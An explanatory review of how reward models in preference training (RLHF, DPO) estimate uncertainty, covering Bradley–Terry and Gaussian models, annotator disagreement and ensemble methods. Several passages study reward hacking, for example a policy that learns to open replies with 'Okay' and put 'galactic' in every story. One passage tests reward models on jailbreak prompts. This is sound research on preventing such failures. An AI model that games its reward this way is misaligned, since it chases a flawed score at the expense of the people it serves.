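# Uncertainty estimates as a safeguard when language models are trained on preferences

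## How preference training works and how it goes wrong

Preference training adjusts a language model using judgements about which of two responses is better. A model trained only on large amounts of text can continue a passage, but it has no particular tendency to be helpful. No program can check whether advice is tactful or a story is good, but people can compare two answers, and they often find that easier than writing a good one. So developers collect comparisons, fit a scoring rule to them, and train the language model to produce responses that score well. This is commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

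The scoring rule is an estimate based on a limited number of comparisons by people who do not always agree, and training then pushes the model hard toward responses that score well. A response can score well because it is good or because the score is wrong, and both earn the same reward. As a safeguard, researchers have proposed estimating how uncertain each score is and having the model learn less from the more uncertain ones.

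### From comparisons to a trained model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard pipeline. The developer first fine-tunes the model on examples of good responses to produce the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The reference policy writes two responses to each of many prompts, and a labeller picks the better one. Each record in the preference data holds a prompt, a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$.

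Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how the choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

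If two responses to a prompt have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and an 88% chance if the gap is 2. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change these chances, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt.

The reward model is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Its parameters $\phi$ minimise

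$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

which amounts to making the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. Note that the output is one number per response, with nothing attached to indicate how well the data support it.

The developer then trains the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

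The second term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

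This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The exponential turns small reward errors into large differences in weight. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reward model overrates a response by 0.5, that response gets $e^5$, or about 148, times the weight of an equally good response with a correct score. Real training stops well short of the exact solution but moves toward it.

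The same equation yields direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rafailov and colleagues solve it for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, so the extra term cancels, and one can fit the policy to the comparisons directly. Write $\rho_\theta(x,y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for how much more probable the policy in training makes a response than the reference policy did. The loss is then

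$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the policy's own log-ratio in place of the score. DPO needs no separate reward model and draws no samples during training, but it still implicitly estimates a reward from the same finite data.

### Where learned preference rewards remain in use

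Much reinforcement learning of language models no longer uses preferences. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer or run the tests. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe such verifiable rewards as the current standard, in part because they withstand much longer optimisation. Preference rewards are still used where no such check exists, and the paper's two cases are clinical counselling and creative writing. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) likewise reserves learned preference models for open-ended generation that has no ground truth. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, also uses an off-the-shelf reward model for open-ended quality, and warns that Bradley–Terry scores are unbounded and noisy.

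Some developers, however, now use a generative reward model, a language model that judges responses in text rather than through a single added layer. The one in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) compares each response with a fixed reference answer, and its developers train it on preference pairs with a loss much like the one above. DeepSeek dropped conventional scalar reward models altogether in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For hard-to-check tasks, it relies on written rubrics, a generative reward model and a small set of human annotations. Most research on reward uncertainty concerns scalar models, so it applies to a system like DeepSeek-V4's only by analogy.

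Reflection, the developer of the open-weight model Beam, relies more on human comparisons. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it collects new human judgements every two weeks on responses from its latest checkpoints, with five annotators per pair, and uses them to recalibrate a generative reward model. It regards these labels as its main defence against the policy drifting away from what people prefer while its reward rises. As the model improved, the annotators' main priority also changed from how fully a response covered the request to how focused it was, which a reward model fitted only at the start would not have captured.

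### How optimisation finds the errors

Suppose a prompt has ten equally good candidate responses, and the reward model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The top-scoring response is the one with the highest error, which averages about 1.54. With 100 candidates, the average rises to about 2.51. So even if a reward model is unbiased on any response chosen in advance, it can badly overestimate the response that optimisation selects.

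Best-of-n sampling does this by drawing $n$ responses and keeping the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning does it more gradually. In the widely used GRPO algorithm, the policy generates a group of responses to each prompt (Baldo and colleagues used 16), and the update makes those with above-average scores more likely, including any that are above average only because of an error in their score.

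Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is optimised against a reward model for a long time. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judgement. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these to fit smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each small model and tracked its scores from both the small model and the gold model. The small model's score kept climbing while the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern called overoptimisation or reward hacking.

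The curves turned out to be regular. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the price of the KL penalty). For best-of-n the peak comes at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from runs with $n$ up to 1,000, then tested it at 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance.

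Lucky errors alone do not explain the fall. If true quality and error are independent and both normal, Gao and colleagues show, then a response that scores $s$ above average is better than average by

$$s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

in expectation. With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. That is a disappointment, but more selection still means better responses on average. For quality to go down, something else has to be wrong.

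Choosing the highest-scoring response can lower quality simply because the reward model's errors are larger on some responses than on others. Suppose one familiar response has a true quality of 1 and an exact score, while 100 unfamiliar responses have a true quality of 0 and scores with errors of standard deviation 1. The highest score among the unfamiliar responses will be about 2.5, so one of them will almost always win. Choosing it over the familiar response raises the score by about 1.5 and lowers quality by 1. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in quality in their own experiments to a related failure, in which the policy produces text outside the range that the reward model learned from. For instance, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

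The KL penalty helped little in their runs. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without the penalty, so adding the penalty worked like stopping early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. The penalty's weak effect makes some sense, because the penalty does not depend on how uncertain the reward model is. It is the same for moving probability towards a response the reward model scores reliably as for moving it equally far towards one it scores unreliably. In theory, fresh labels help more. If the policy covers the same distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model fitted for each, the formula predicts an extra gold score of $\beta d \log k$, assuming the constants stay the same from round to round.

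The gold model always marked the response it scored higher as the winner, so the labels contained no random disagreement. Overoptimisation still appeared, which shows that it does not require inconsistent labellers. The experiment's main weakness is that its "truth" was another reward model of the same family, so it could not reveal ways in which reward models as a class differ from human judgement.

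*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern for DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The reinforcement-learning formula above fitted those results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

Reward hacking also occurs in newer models. Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps against preference reward models and checked it on outside benchmarks. In counselling, the reward rose throughout, while the benchmark score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. In creative writing, the benchmark score fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. When the researchers retrained the reward model on the bad habits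 they had found, new hacking still appeared. The benchmarks are only proxies for quality, but using "galactic" in nearly every story is clearly a fault, whatever the benchmark score.

### Ten reward models and a proposal

A developer who trains one reward model gets one score per response and can't tell how much that score would change if the model were retrained. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, then used all ten to score a correct answer to the question of who created Superman. The scores differed widely. Across four sets of test prompts, the variance of the ten scores for a preferred response ranged from 3 to 14, or a standard deviation of roughly 2 to 4.

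Some of that spread could be harmless, because adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the preferences a Bradley–Terry model predicts. Banerjee and colleagues checked this by measuring the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, where any such constant cancels. The gap also varied substantially from model to model.

The ten reward models shared everything except their output layers, however. To save computation, the researchers partly trained one reward model on a dataset of about 50,000 comparisons, froze its body, and trained ten separate output layers on top. Ten fully separate models might well disagree more. On the other hand, the researchers trained the output layers for only half a pass through the data, so part of the spread may be left over from their starting values. *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024), an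 earlier version of the work, attributes the variation to small datasets, the random order of training examples, and stopping after one or two passes, all of which are normal practice.

If reward models disagree about a response, that is some evidence that the data do not determine its reward. This suggests a safeguard that detects where the reward is uncertain and changes the policy less there, or not at all. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods from ETH Zurich, lists penalising uncertain rewards and filtering them out as the two common ways to limit these changes.

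Estimation uncertainty (also called epistemic) matters most here. It is the kind of doubt about the reward that more or better data would reduce. Data noise (also called aleatoric) is variation in the labels that remains no matter how many are collected, for example because people have different tastes. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) draw the distinction along the same lines in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*.

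Banerjee and colleagues illustrate the proposal with a choice among three options. The estimate for the worst option is very uncertain and sometimes comes out highest by chance, while the estimates for the other two are reliable. A policy that follows only the estimates has a 39% chance of doing worse than choosing at random, compared with 0.15% for a policy that also accounts for their variances. The improvement is large because the example favors the method, with errors that are independent of one another and a policy that receives the correct variance of each estimate. An ordinary reward model doesn't supply variances, so a developer also has to estimate them from the same limited data.

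## Theory: estimation error and noise in the data

A developer who wants a variance for each reward must first decide what the variance should measure. Three annotators can split 2–1 over a pair of responses because the sample is small, while three thousand can split evenly because the responses suit different people. Both splits look like uncertainty, but more labels settle only the first. A penalty that makes sense for a small sample can do harm if the developer applies it to a lasting difference in taste.

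### The variance of the next label

Take one prompt with two responses, A and B, and let $p$ be the share of the whole pool of annotators who would prefer A. Let $Y$ be 1 if the next annotator picks A and 0 otherwise. If the developer knew $p$, the variance of $Y$ would be $p(1-p)$, as for a biased coin. In practice the developer has only a range of plausible values for $p$, and the variance of the next label is

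$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] + \mathrm{Var}(p).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$ is the data noise and $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is the estimation uncertainty. *RewardUQ* applies this standard decomposition to preference labels.

To see how the two parts behave, suppose every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible before any votes come in. After $a$ votes for A and $b$ for B, the best estimate of $p$ is $m = (a+1)/(a+b+2)$, and the variance of $p$ is $m(1-m)/(a+b+3)$.

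| Vote | Estimated share preferring A | Data noise | Estimation uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 2,000–1,000 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.00007 | 0.22 |
| 1,500–1,500 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00008 | 0.25 |

The totals are nearly the same, so a developer can't use them to decide whether to collect more labels. More labels would help with the 2–1 vote, where a few dozen could easily reverse the estimate, but another thousand would change almost nothing for the 1,500–1,500 vote.

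The difference is larger when measured in reward scores, the units that training uses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores is $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. The 2–1 vote implies a gap of about 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1.0, while the even split among 3,000 implies a gap of 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. Estimation uncertainty matters more for reward hacking than noise in the data does, because optimisation favours responses whose scores are too high. Such errors can be large in the first case but are very small in the second, where a well-fitted reward model gives both responses the same score and so training favours neither.

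Real preference data rarely look like the table. Most pairs get between one and five labels, so a reward model has to generalise from other prompts. Its value for $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ therefore depends on how similar it assumes different prompts to be. If that assumption is wrong, the estimated variance can be tiny even when the score is badly off.

### Noise in the label or noise in the reward

In the Bradley–Terry model, each response has one fixed reward that the developer doesn't know. All the noise is in the label, which is random with a probability given by the logistic curve. *RewardUQ* notes that under this assumption the reward contains no data noise, so any variance a developer attaches to it is estimation uncertainty.

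The drawback is that the model can represent disagreement among annotators only by shrinking the gap between scores. Two equally dull responses therefore get the same gap, zero, as two responses that each delight half the annotators and annoy the other half.

A Gaussian reward model instead gives each response a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, which describe how reactions to it vary. If each reaction is an independent draw from its response's distribution, the chance of preferring A is

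$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The wider the spreads, the closer the probability gets to 50%.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trained language-model reward models of this kind, along with a version that assigns probabilities to a set of evenly spaced reward values. They attribute the spread to hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. They state that the spread would remain even with infinite data. It is therefore the wrong quantity to use in a penalty meant for estimation uncertainty.

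Their main test used a public dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The researchers hid which instruction applied to which label, and the method detected the conflict without that information. The text of the responses accounted for 89% of the variance in reward for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels, 77% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels, and 53% for one trained on the mixture. The version with evenly spaced values gave 63%, 53% and 41% on the same three sets, the same pattern at lower levels. The comparison between datasets therefore seems more trustworthy than any single percentage.

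Hidden context also changes what a standard reward model converges to. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons of random pairs, it ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to the average chance of beating another response. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot that could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, for illustration, that mentioning the grant makes the response 1 unit less useful to 80% of users and 20 units more useful to the other 20%. Average usefulness then rises by 3.2, but 80% of users prefer the response without it, so the reward model learns a gap of about −1.4. More labels would only make that estimate more precise. They also prove that no method can always recover average usefulness from comparisons alone, because a comparison records which response a person prefers but not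 by how much.

### Why comparisons cannot fix the scale

Gaussian reward models have a further problem that Bradley–Terry models avoid. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that pairwise labels cannot determine the scale of the means and spreads. The proof takes one line. Multiply every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number $c$:

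$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{c\,r_A - c\,r_B}{\sqrt{c^2 s_A^2 + c^2 s_B^2}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right).$$

Multiplying the rewards and the noise by the same factor leaves every preference probability unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine the scale. A Bradley–Terry model avoids this problem because its logistic curve has a fixed width, so a given difference in reward always means the same chance of being preferred.

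Rescaling the means and variances can change which response a developer selects. Suppose response A has mean 1 and variance 0.9, response B has mean 0 and variance 0.1, and the developer scores each response by its mean minus 0.2 times its variance. A scores 0.82 and B scores −0.02, so the developer selects A. Multiplying the means by 10 and the variances by 100 leaves the fit to the data unchanged, but A now scores −8 and B scores −2, so the developer selects B.

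| | A: mean, variance | B: mean, variance | Chance of preferring A | Penalised score of A | Penalised score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale | 1, 0.9 | 0, 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.82 | −0.02 |
| Rescaled | 10, 90 | 0, 10 | 0.84 | −8 | −2 |

The rule picks A on the original scale and B after rescaling. Variance grows with the square of the scale, so the penalty with weight 0.2 is now ten times as large relative to the means. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation avoids this reversal, because the standard deviation and the mean grow by the same factor. Even then, annotators compare responses only within a prompt, so the scale could in principle differ between prompts, and a penalised reward could count for more on some prompts than on others.

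Fang and colleagues repair the model by adding judgements of single responses. Choose two quality thresholds $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, for instance "acceptable" and "good", and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the chances that a reaction to the response reaches each. With $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$,

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

With the thresholds at 0 and 1, if 84% of reactions reach the lower one and 50% reach the upper one, then $z_1$ is about 1 and $z_2$ is 0, so the response has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. If only 69% reach the lower threshold and 50% still reach the upper one, the mean is 1 but the standard deviation is 2. A single threshold would not be enough, because it gives one equation for two unknowns, the mean and the standard deviation. The thresholds define an arbitrary unit of quality, so a developer who moved them further apart would have to retune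 any penalty on the variance.

The researchers also bound the error of the resulting estimates. The bound depends on the size of the smaller dataset, so millions of comparisons can't make up for a shortage of threshold labels. In a simulation with known means and spreads, the two-threshold model recovered both, but models trained on comparisons alone did not.

The evidence from real preference data is harder to interpret. Fang and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on four datasets with split votes. RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. On this benchmark, models trained on the MultiPref dataset scored 71.7% with the Bradley–Terry loss, 73.2% with a plain Gaussian model and 78–82% with thresholds. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the gains were small or absent. One threshold model trained on MultiPref scored 58.2% there, compared with 59.3%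 for the Bradley–Terry model.

The RewardBench gain is hard to interpret because of how the threshold labels were made. Existing datasets lack them, so the researchers generated them with an external reward model or with a DeepSeek model acting as judge. The external reward model alone scores 93.1% on RewardBench. None of the baselines received the extra labels, so some of the improvement could come from copying a stronger judge rather than from the fixed scale. The proof also requires the share of people who would find a response acceptable, which is different from a single judge's verdict.

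In a small reinforcement-learning run scored by a larger reward model, quality fell quickly when the policy trained against the plain Gaussian model or a Bradley–Terry model fitted to majority votes, but held up with the two-threshold models. Fang and colleagues do not list the Bradley–Terry model fitted to vote shares among the quick failures, so simply keeping the vote shares may help.

Ratings can serve the same purpose as thresholds. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) fit a Gaussian output to numerical ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and coherence, so the rating scale sets the unit. They use the variance of that output to measure noise in the data, and the disagreement among three such models to measure estimation uncertainty. They concede that the two are usually hard to tell apart, and propose filtering out responses that score high on either.

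*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) predicts a probability for every point on a rating scale and uses the labels "good", "normal" and "bad" to tie the scale to quality. The distribution can have two peaks, one for people who like a response and one for those who don't, which neither a Gaussian nor a Bradley–Terry model can represent. The paper also treats the width of the distribution as a measure of the model's confidence. This again conflates estimation error with noise in the data, because a model with ample data on a divisive response should predict a wide distribution and be confident in that prediction.

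### Annotators of differing reliability

So far every annotator's label has counted equally. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let reliability vary with what is known about the annotator. In their model, an annotator with characteristics $a$ prefers A with probability

$$P(A \succ B \mid a) = \sigma\big(\kappa(a)\,[r(A) - r(B)]\big),$$

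where $\kappa(a)$ is a reliability factor learned from the data. If the reward gap is 1, an annotator with $\kappa = 2$ picks the better response 88% of the time and one with $\kappa = 0.5$ picks it 62% of the time. At $\kappa = 0$ the choice is a coin flip, and a negative value means that the annotator tends to pick the worse response. Reliable annotators are worth a lot in this model: for two nearly equal responses, a label from someone with $\kappa = 2$ carries four times as much information about the gap as a label from someone with $\kappa = 1$.

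Scale is ambiguous here too, because only the product of $\kappa$ and the reward gap affects the labels. Doubling one and halving the other leaves the labels unchanged. Liu and colleagues resolve this by fixing one component of $\kappa$ in advance.

They then derive a confidence interval for each reward. The reward is a weighted sum of features $\phi$ that a language model computes from the prompt and response, and the 95% interval is

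$$\hat r \pm 1.96\,\sqrt{\phi^{\top} S\,\phi \,/\, n},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $S$ is large in directions where the comparisons carry little information. This is estimation uncertainty in the strict sense, since the interval narrows in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Having to estimate reliability as well makes it wider.

In simulations that satisfied the model's assumptions, the nominal 95% intervals for the reward contained the true value 92–94% of the time with 200 comparisons and about 95% of the time with 600. The researchers then fitted the model to PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, which they turned into 42,306 comparisons. For one prompt, a request for a film review, the two responses scored 0.494 and 0.472. The interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18, so the data give little indication of which response is better, though an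 ordinary reward model would have ranked the first higher. When the researchers compared two language models on 805 prompts, counting a tie whenever the interval for the difference contained zero, one model had only six more wins than losses.

Liu and colleagues also tried picking the response with the highest lower bound instead of the highest estimate. With 20 to 128 candidates per prompt, this improved the average score from a separate, stronger reward model by 0.7% to 2.2%. The lower bound did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, which include variants that also penalise short answers or distance from the reference policy. They give no error bars for these averages, so the consistency of the improvement is more persuasive than its size.

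The intervals cover only sampling error. They are valid only if the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. If it isn't, a large dataset produces a narrow interval around a wrong value.

The reliability factors deserve more suspicion. In the fitted model, reliability rises with age up to 64 and is higher for people who are somewhat familiar with language models, which is plausible. It is also higher for people in the United States. Liu and colleagues interpret such coefficients as differences in rationality, but the model allows only one shared reward, so anyone whose tastes differ from it will look unreliable. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones. The model can fit this well by learning that short answers are better and that the 30% have a negative $\kappa$. Estimated reliability might be higher for US participants just because the shared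 reward is closer to American tastes.

### Mistakes, tastes and absent preferences

How much disagreement comes from error is partly an empirical question. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Leaving out cases where every annotator saw a tie or only a slight difference, they found that annotators disagreed about which response was better for 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the likely causes, allowing more than one per pair.

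| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Only the last row mainly covers possible mistakes by one annotator, such as missing a false statement. The other rows mostly cover cases where both annotators could defend their choice. The percentages are rough because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately when they coded the same pairs independently. Still, the gap between errors and the other causes combined is too large for this imprecision to reverse.

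Standard reward models do not reflect disagreement between annotators. On HelpSteer2, a model trained to predict average helpfulness ratings scored the two responses in a pair 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed, and 1.34 points apart when some strongly favoured one response and others strongly favoured the other. A policy trained on those scores would be rewarded nearly as much for taking a side in disputed cases as in clear ones. Majority voting is part of the cause, because it gives a 3–2 split and a 5–0 vote the same label. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues found the same problem in models trained on every individual label, which suggests that those models had not learned to recognise which pairs people disagree about. Reward models that predict a distribution were better at recognising these pairs.

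*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) finds that the scores of reward models and language-model judges correlate much less well with average human ratings when annotators disagree about the responses to open-ended questions.

Disagreement can also damage the estimate itself. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to rely on superficial cues such as text format. If half the annotators want detail and half want brevity, their votes on length cancel out, and any other feature that happens to correlate with the labels can dominate. Data noise can therefore produce the kind of error that optimisation exploits, and collecting more labels of the same sort wouldn't remove it.

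Some labels may express no preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotations range from stable preferences, through weak ones that the task partly creates, to answers people give only because they have to click something. The decomposition handles this last case poorly. If a thousand annotators have no view and 60% of them click the response on the left, $p$ is estimated precisely at 0.6, but it reflects where the responses appear on the screen. Swapping their order or asking the same people again a week later would expose this, but a larger sample would not.

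### What each kind calls for

Developers can reduce estimation uncertainty by collecting more labels on the response in question or on similar ones. Until they have those labels, they can keep the policy from relying on the score.

A soft label records disagreement among annotators by storing the share who preferred each response, so a 3–2 vote enters training as 0.6. This share is an estimate of the population share $p$, with variance $p(1-p)/m$ for $m$ votes. If the population is evenly divided, ten votes give a standard deviation of 0.16.

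Developers don't necessarily need ten votes per pair, however. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained language models to state the probability $\hat p$ that people would prefer one response. For each single label $y$, equal to 1 or 0, the model earned a reward of $1-(\hat p-y)^2$, which on average comes to

$$1 - p(1-p) - (\hat p - p)^2.$$

The term $p(1-p)$ is again the data noise, which the model's output can't change. The model does best when it outputs the true share, even though it never sees that share. Using 50,000 labels in total, Li and colleagues found that one label on each of 50,000 pairs worked better than ten labels on each of 5,000, with a mean squared error of 0.076 against 0.097 for one of the two models they trained. The comparison isn't clean, because they used reinforcement learning for the single labels and ordinary fine-tuning for the shares.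 The labels also came from a Gemini model playing different personas, whose disagreements may be more regular than those of real people. A developer would probably still want repeated labels on a sample of pairs, because the predicted shares can't be checked without them.

Even when the shares are accurate, someone has to decide what the policy should do with a 60–40 split. It could follow the majority, ask the user which kind of answer they want, or give extra weight to the people with most at stake, as the Pell Grant example might suggest. A variance can show where this choice is needed, but not which option to choose. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work that treats the choice as normative, and evidence that majority voting under-represents some social groups.

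### Does penalising disagreement favour bland answers?

Penalising disagreement among readers as a risk can reward responses that everyone finds acceptable but nobody likes much. Suppose half of all readers give one story 5 out of 5 and half give it 3, for a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, while everyone gives another story 3.5. If the penalty is more than half a point per unit of standard deviation, the second story scores higher despite its lower average rating.

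Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, a method for choosing among candidate responses, offer two separate justifications for such a penalty. One is about estimation. With $n$ ratings per response and $K$ candidates, a cautious lower bound on a response's average rating is roughly

$$\hat\mu - c\,\hat\sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(K/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its ratings, $c$ is a constant and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of error. Divisive responses get a larger penalty because a few ratings say less about their average. This penalty fades as ratings accumulate: going from 4 ratings to 400 cuts it to a tenth. The objection has little force against it, because a divisive response that really is better on average will win in the end.

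The other justification is risk aversion. Here the method scores a response by $-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-\beta R}]$, where $R$ is the rating of a random reader. For normally distributed ratings, this equals the mean minus $\beta/2$ times the variance. Collecting more ratings does not shrink this penalty, so the objection is arithmetically correct in this case. Whether it is worth accepting a lower mean rating in exchange for lower variance depends on what the low ratings represent.

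The reported results look favourable to the penalty. Zou and colleagues find less disagreement and competitive average quality, and the average human score rose on the most contested prompts. When Fang and colleagues selected responses by a low quantile of the predicted reward instead of its mean, the responses scored higher on the larger reward model they used to measure quality. But average ratings are a poor test for blandness, because a policy could keep its average while losing every response that some people love. Zou and colleagues note that scores from many raters are usually unavailable in deployment. In that case, their method uses the variation in a reward model's scores under small perturbations instead, which may partly reflect the reward model's own errors.

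The strongest case for the penalty comes from safety. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a model. A standard reward model trained on the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. Scoring responses by the bottom 1% of the predicted distribution cut the rate to 20% for the Gaussian version and 13% for the version with evenly spaced values. Both versions picked the more helpful response to harmless prompts about 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the standard model. In this setting, disagreement between annotators often meant that a response was both useful and dangerous, and avoiding some of those responses is worth losing two points of accuracy. With a poem or a film review, disagreement may mean only that some readers like it and others don't, and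 applying the same penalty there is likely to make the writing duller.

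## Held-out tests of uncertainty estimates

A developer who wants to penalise estimation uncertainty must quantify it for every response, which can be done in several ways. The easiest way to test the resulting estimates is on held-out comparisons, labelled pairs that the reward model did not see in training. Good estimates should tend to be larger where the reward model is further from the truth.

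### How to produce an estimate

The most direct method is to train several complete reward models and see where they disagree. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) started every member of their ensemble from the same pretrained language model. They gave each one a randomly initialised last layer that outputs a reward, then fine-tuned the whole network on a random half of the comparisons. The mean of the members' scores is the reward estimate, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty. The drawback is that an ensemble of ten takes ten times as much computation as a single model, both to train and to score a response.

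An ensemble takes less compute if its members share most of the network. *RewardUQ* compares four estimators, including an ensemble of output heads. A frozen language model turns the prompt and response into an embedding $z$, a list of numbers that summarises the text, and each of the 20 heads, which are small networks, computes a reward from $z$. If the embedding has 4,096 numbers, 20 heads of the size used in the paper have about 11 million parameters in total, or roughly 0.1% of an 8-billion-parameter model. But the heads all receive the same $z$, so none of them can use information that it leaves out.

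Low-rank adapters (LoRA) add a small trainable correction to the large weight matrices inside a frozen model. A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has under 1% as many parameters as the matrix. *RewardUQ* trains an ensemble of eight adapters, each with its own output layer. The members can learn to process the text differently, but each needs its own pass through the whole model to score a response.

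Dropout needs only one trained model. It sets randomly chosen numbers in a layer to zero, and developers normally use it only during training. If they leave it on afterwards, the same response gets a different score each time, and the spread of those scores is the uncertainty estimate. *RewardUQ* trains a policy with DPO, applies 20 random dropout masks just before the final layer, and computes DPO's implicit reward under each mask. A weakness is that the developer chooses the dropout rate, which does not fall as data accumulate, so the spread need not narrow either.

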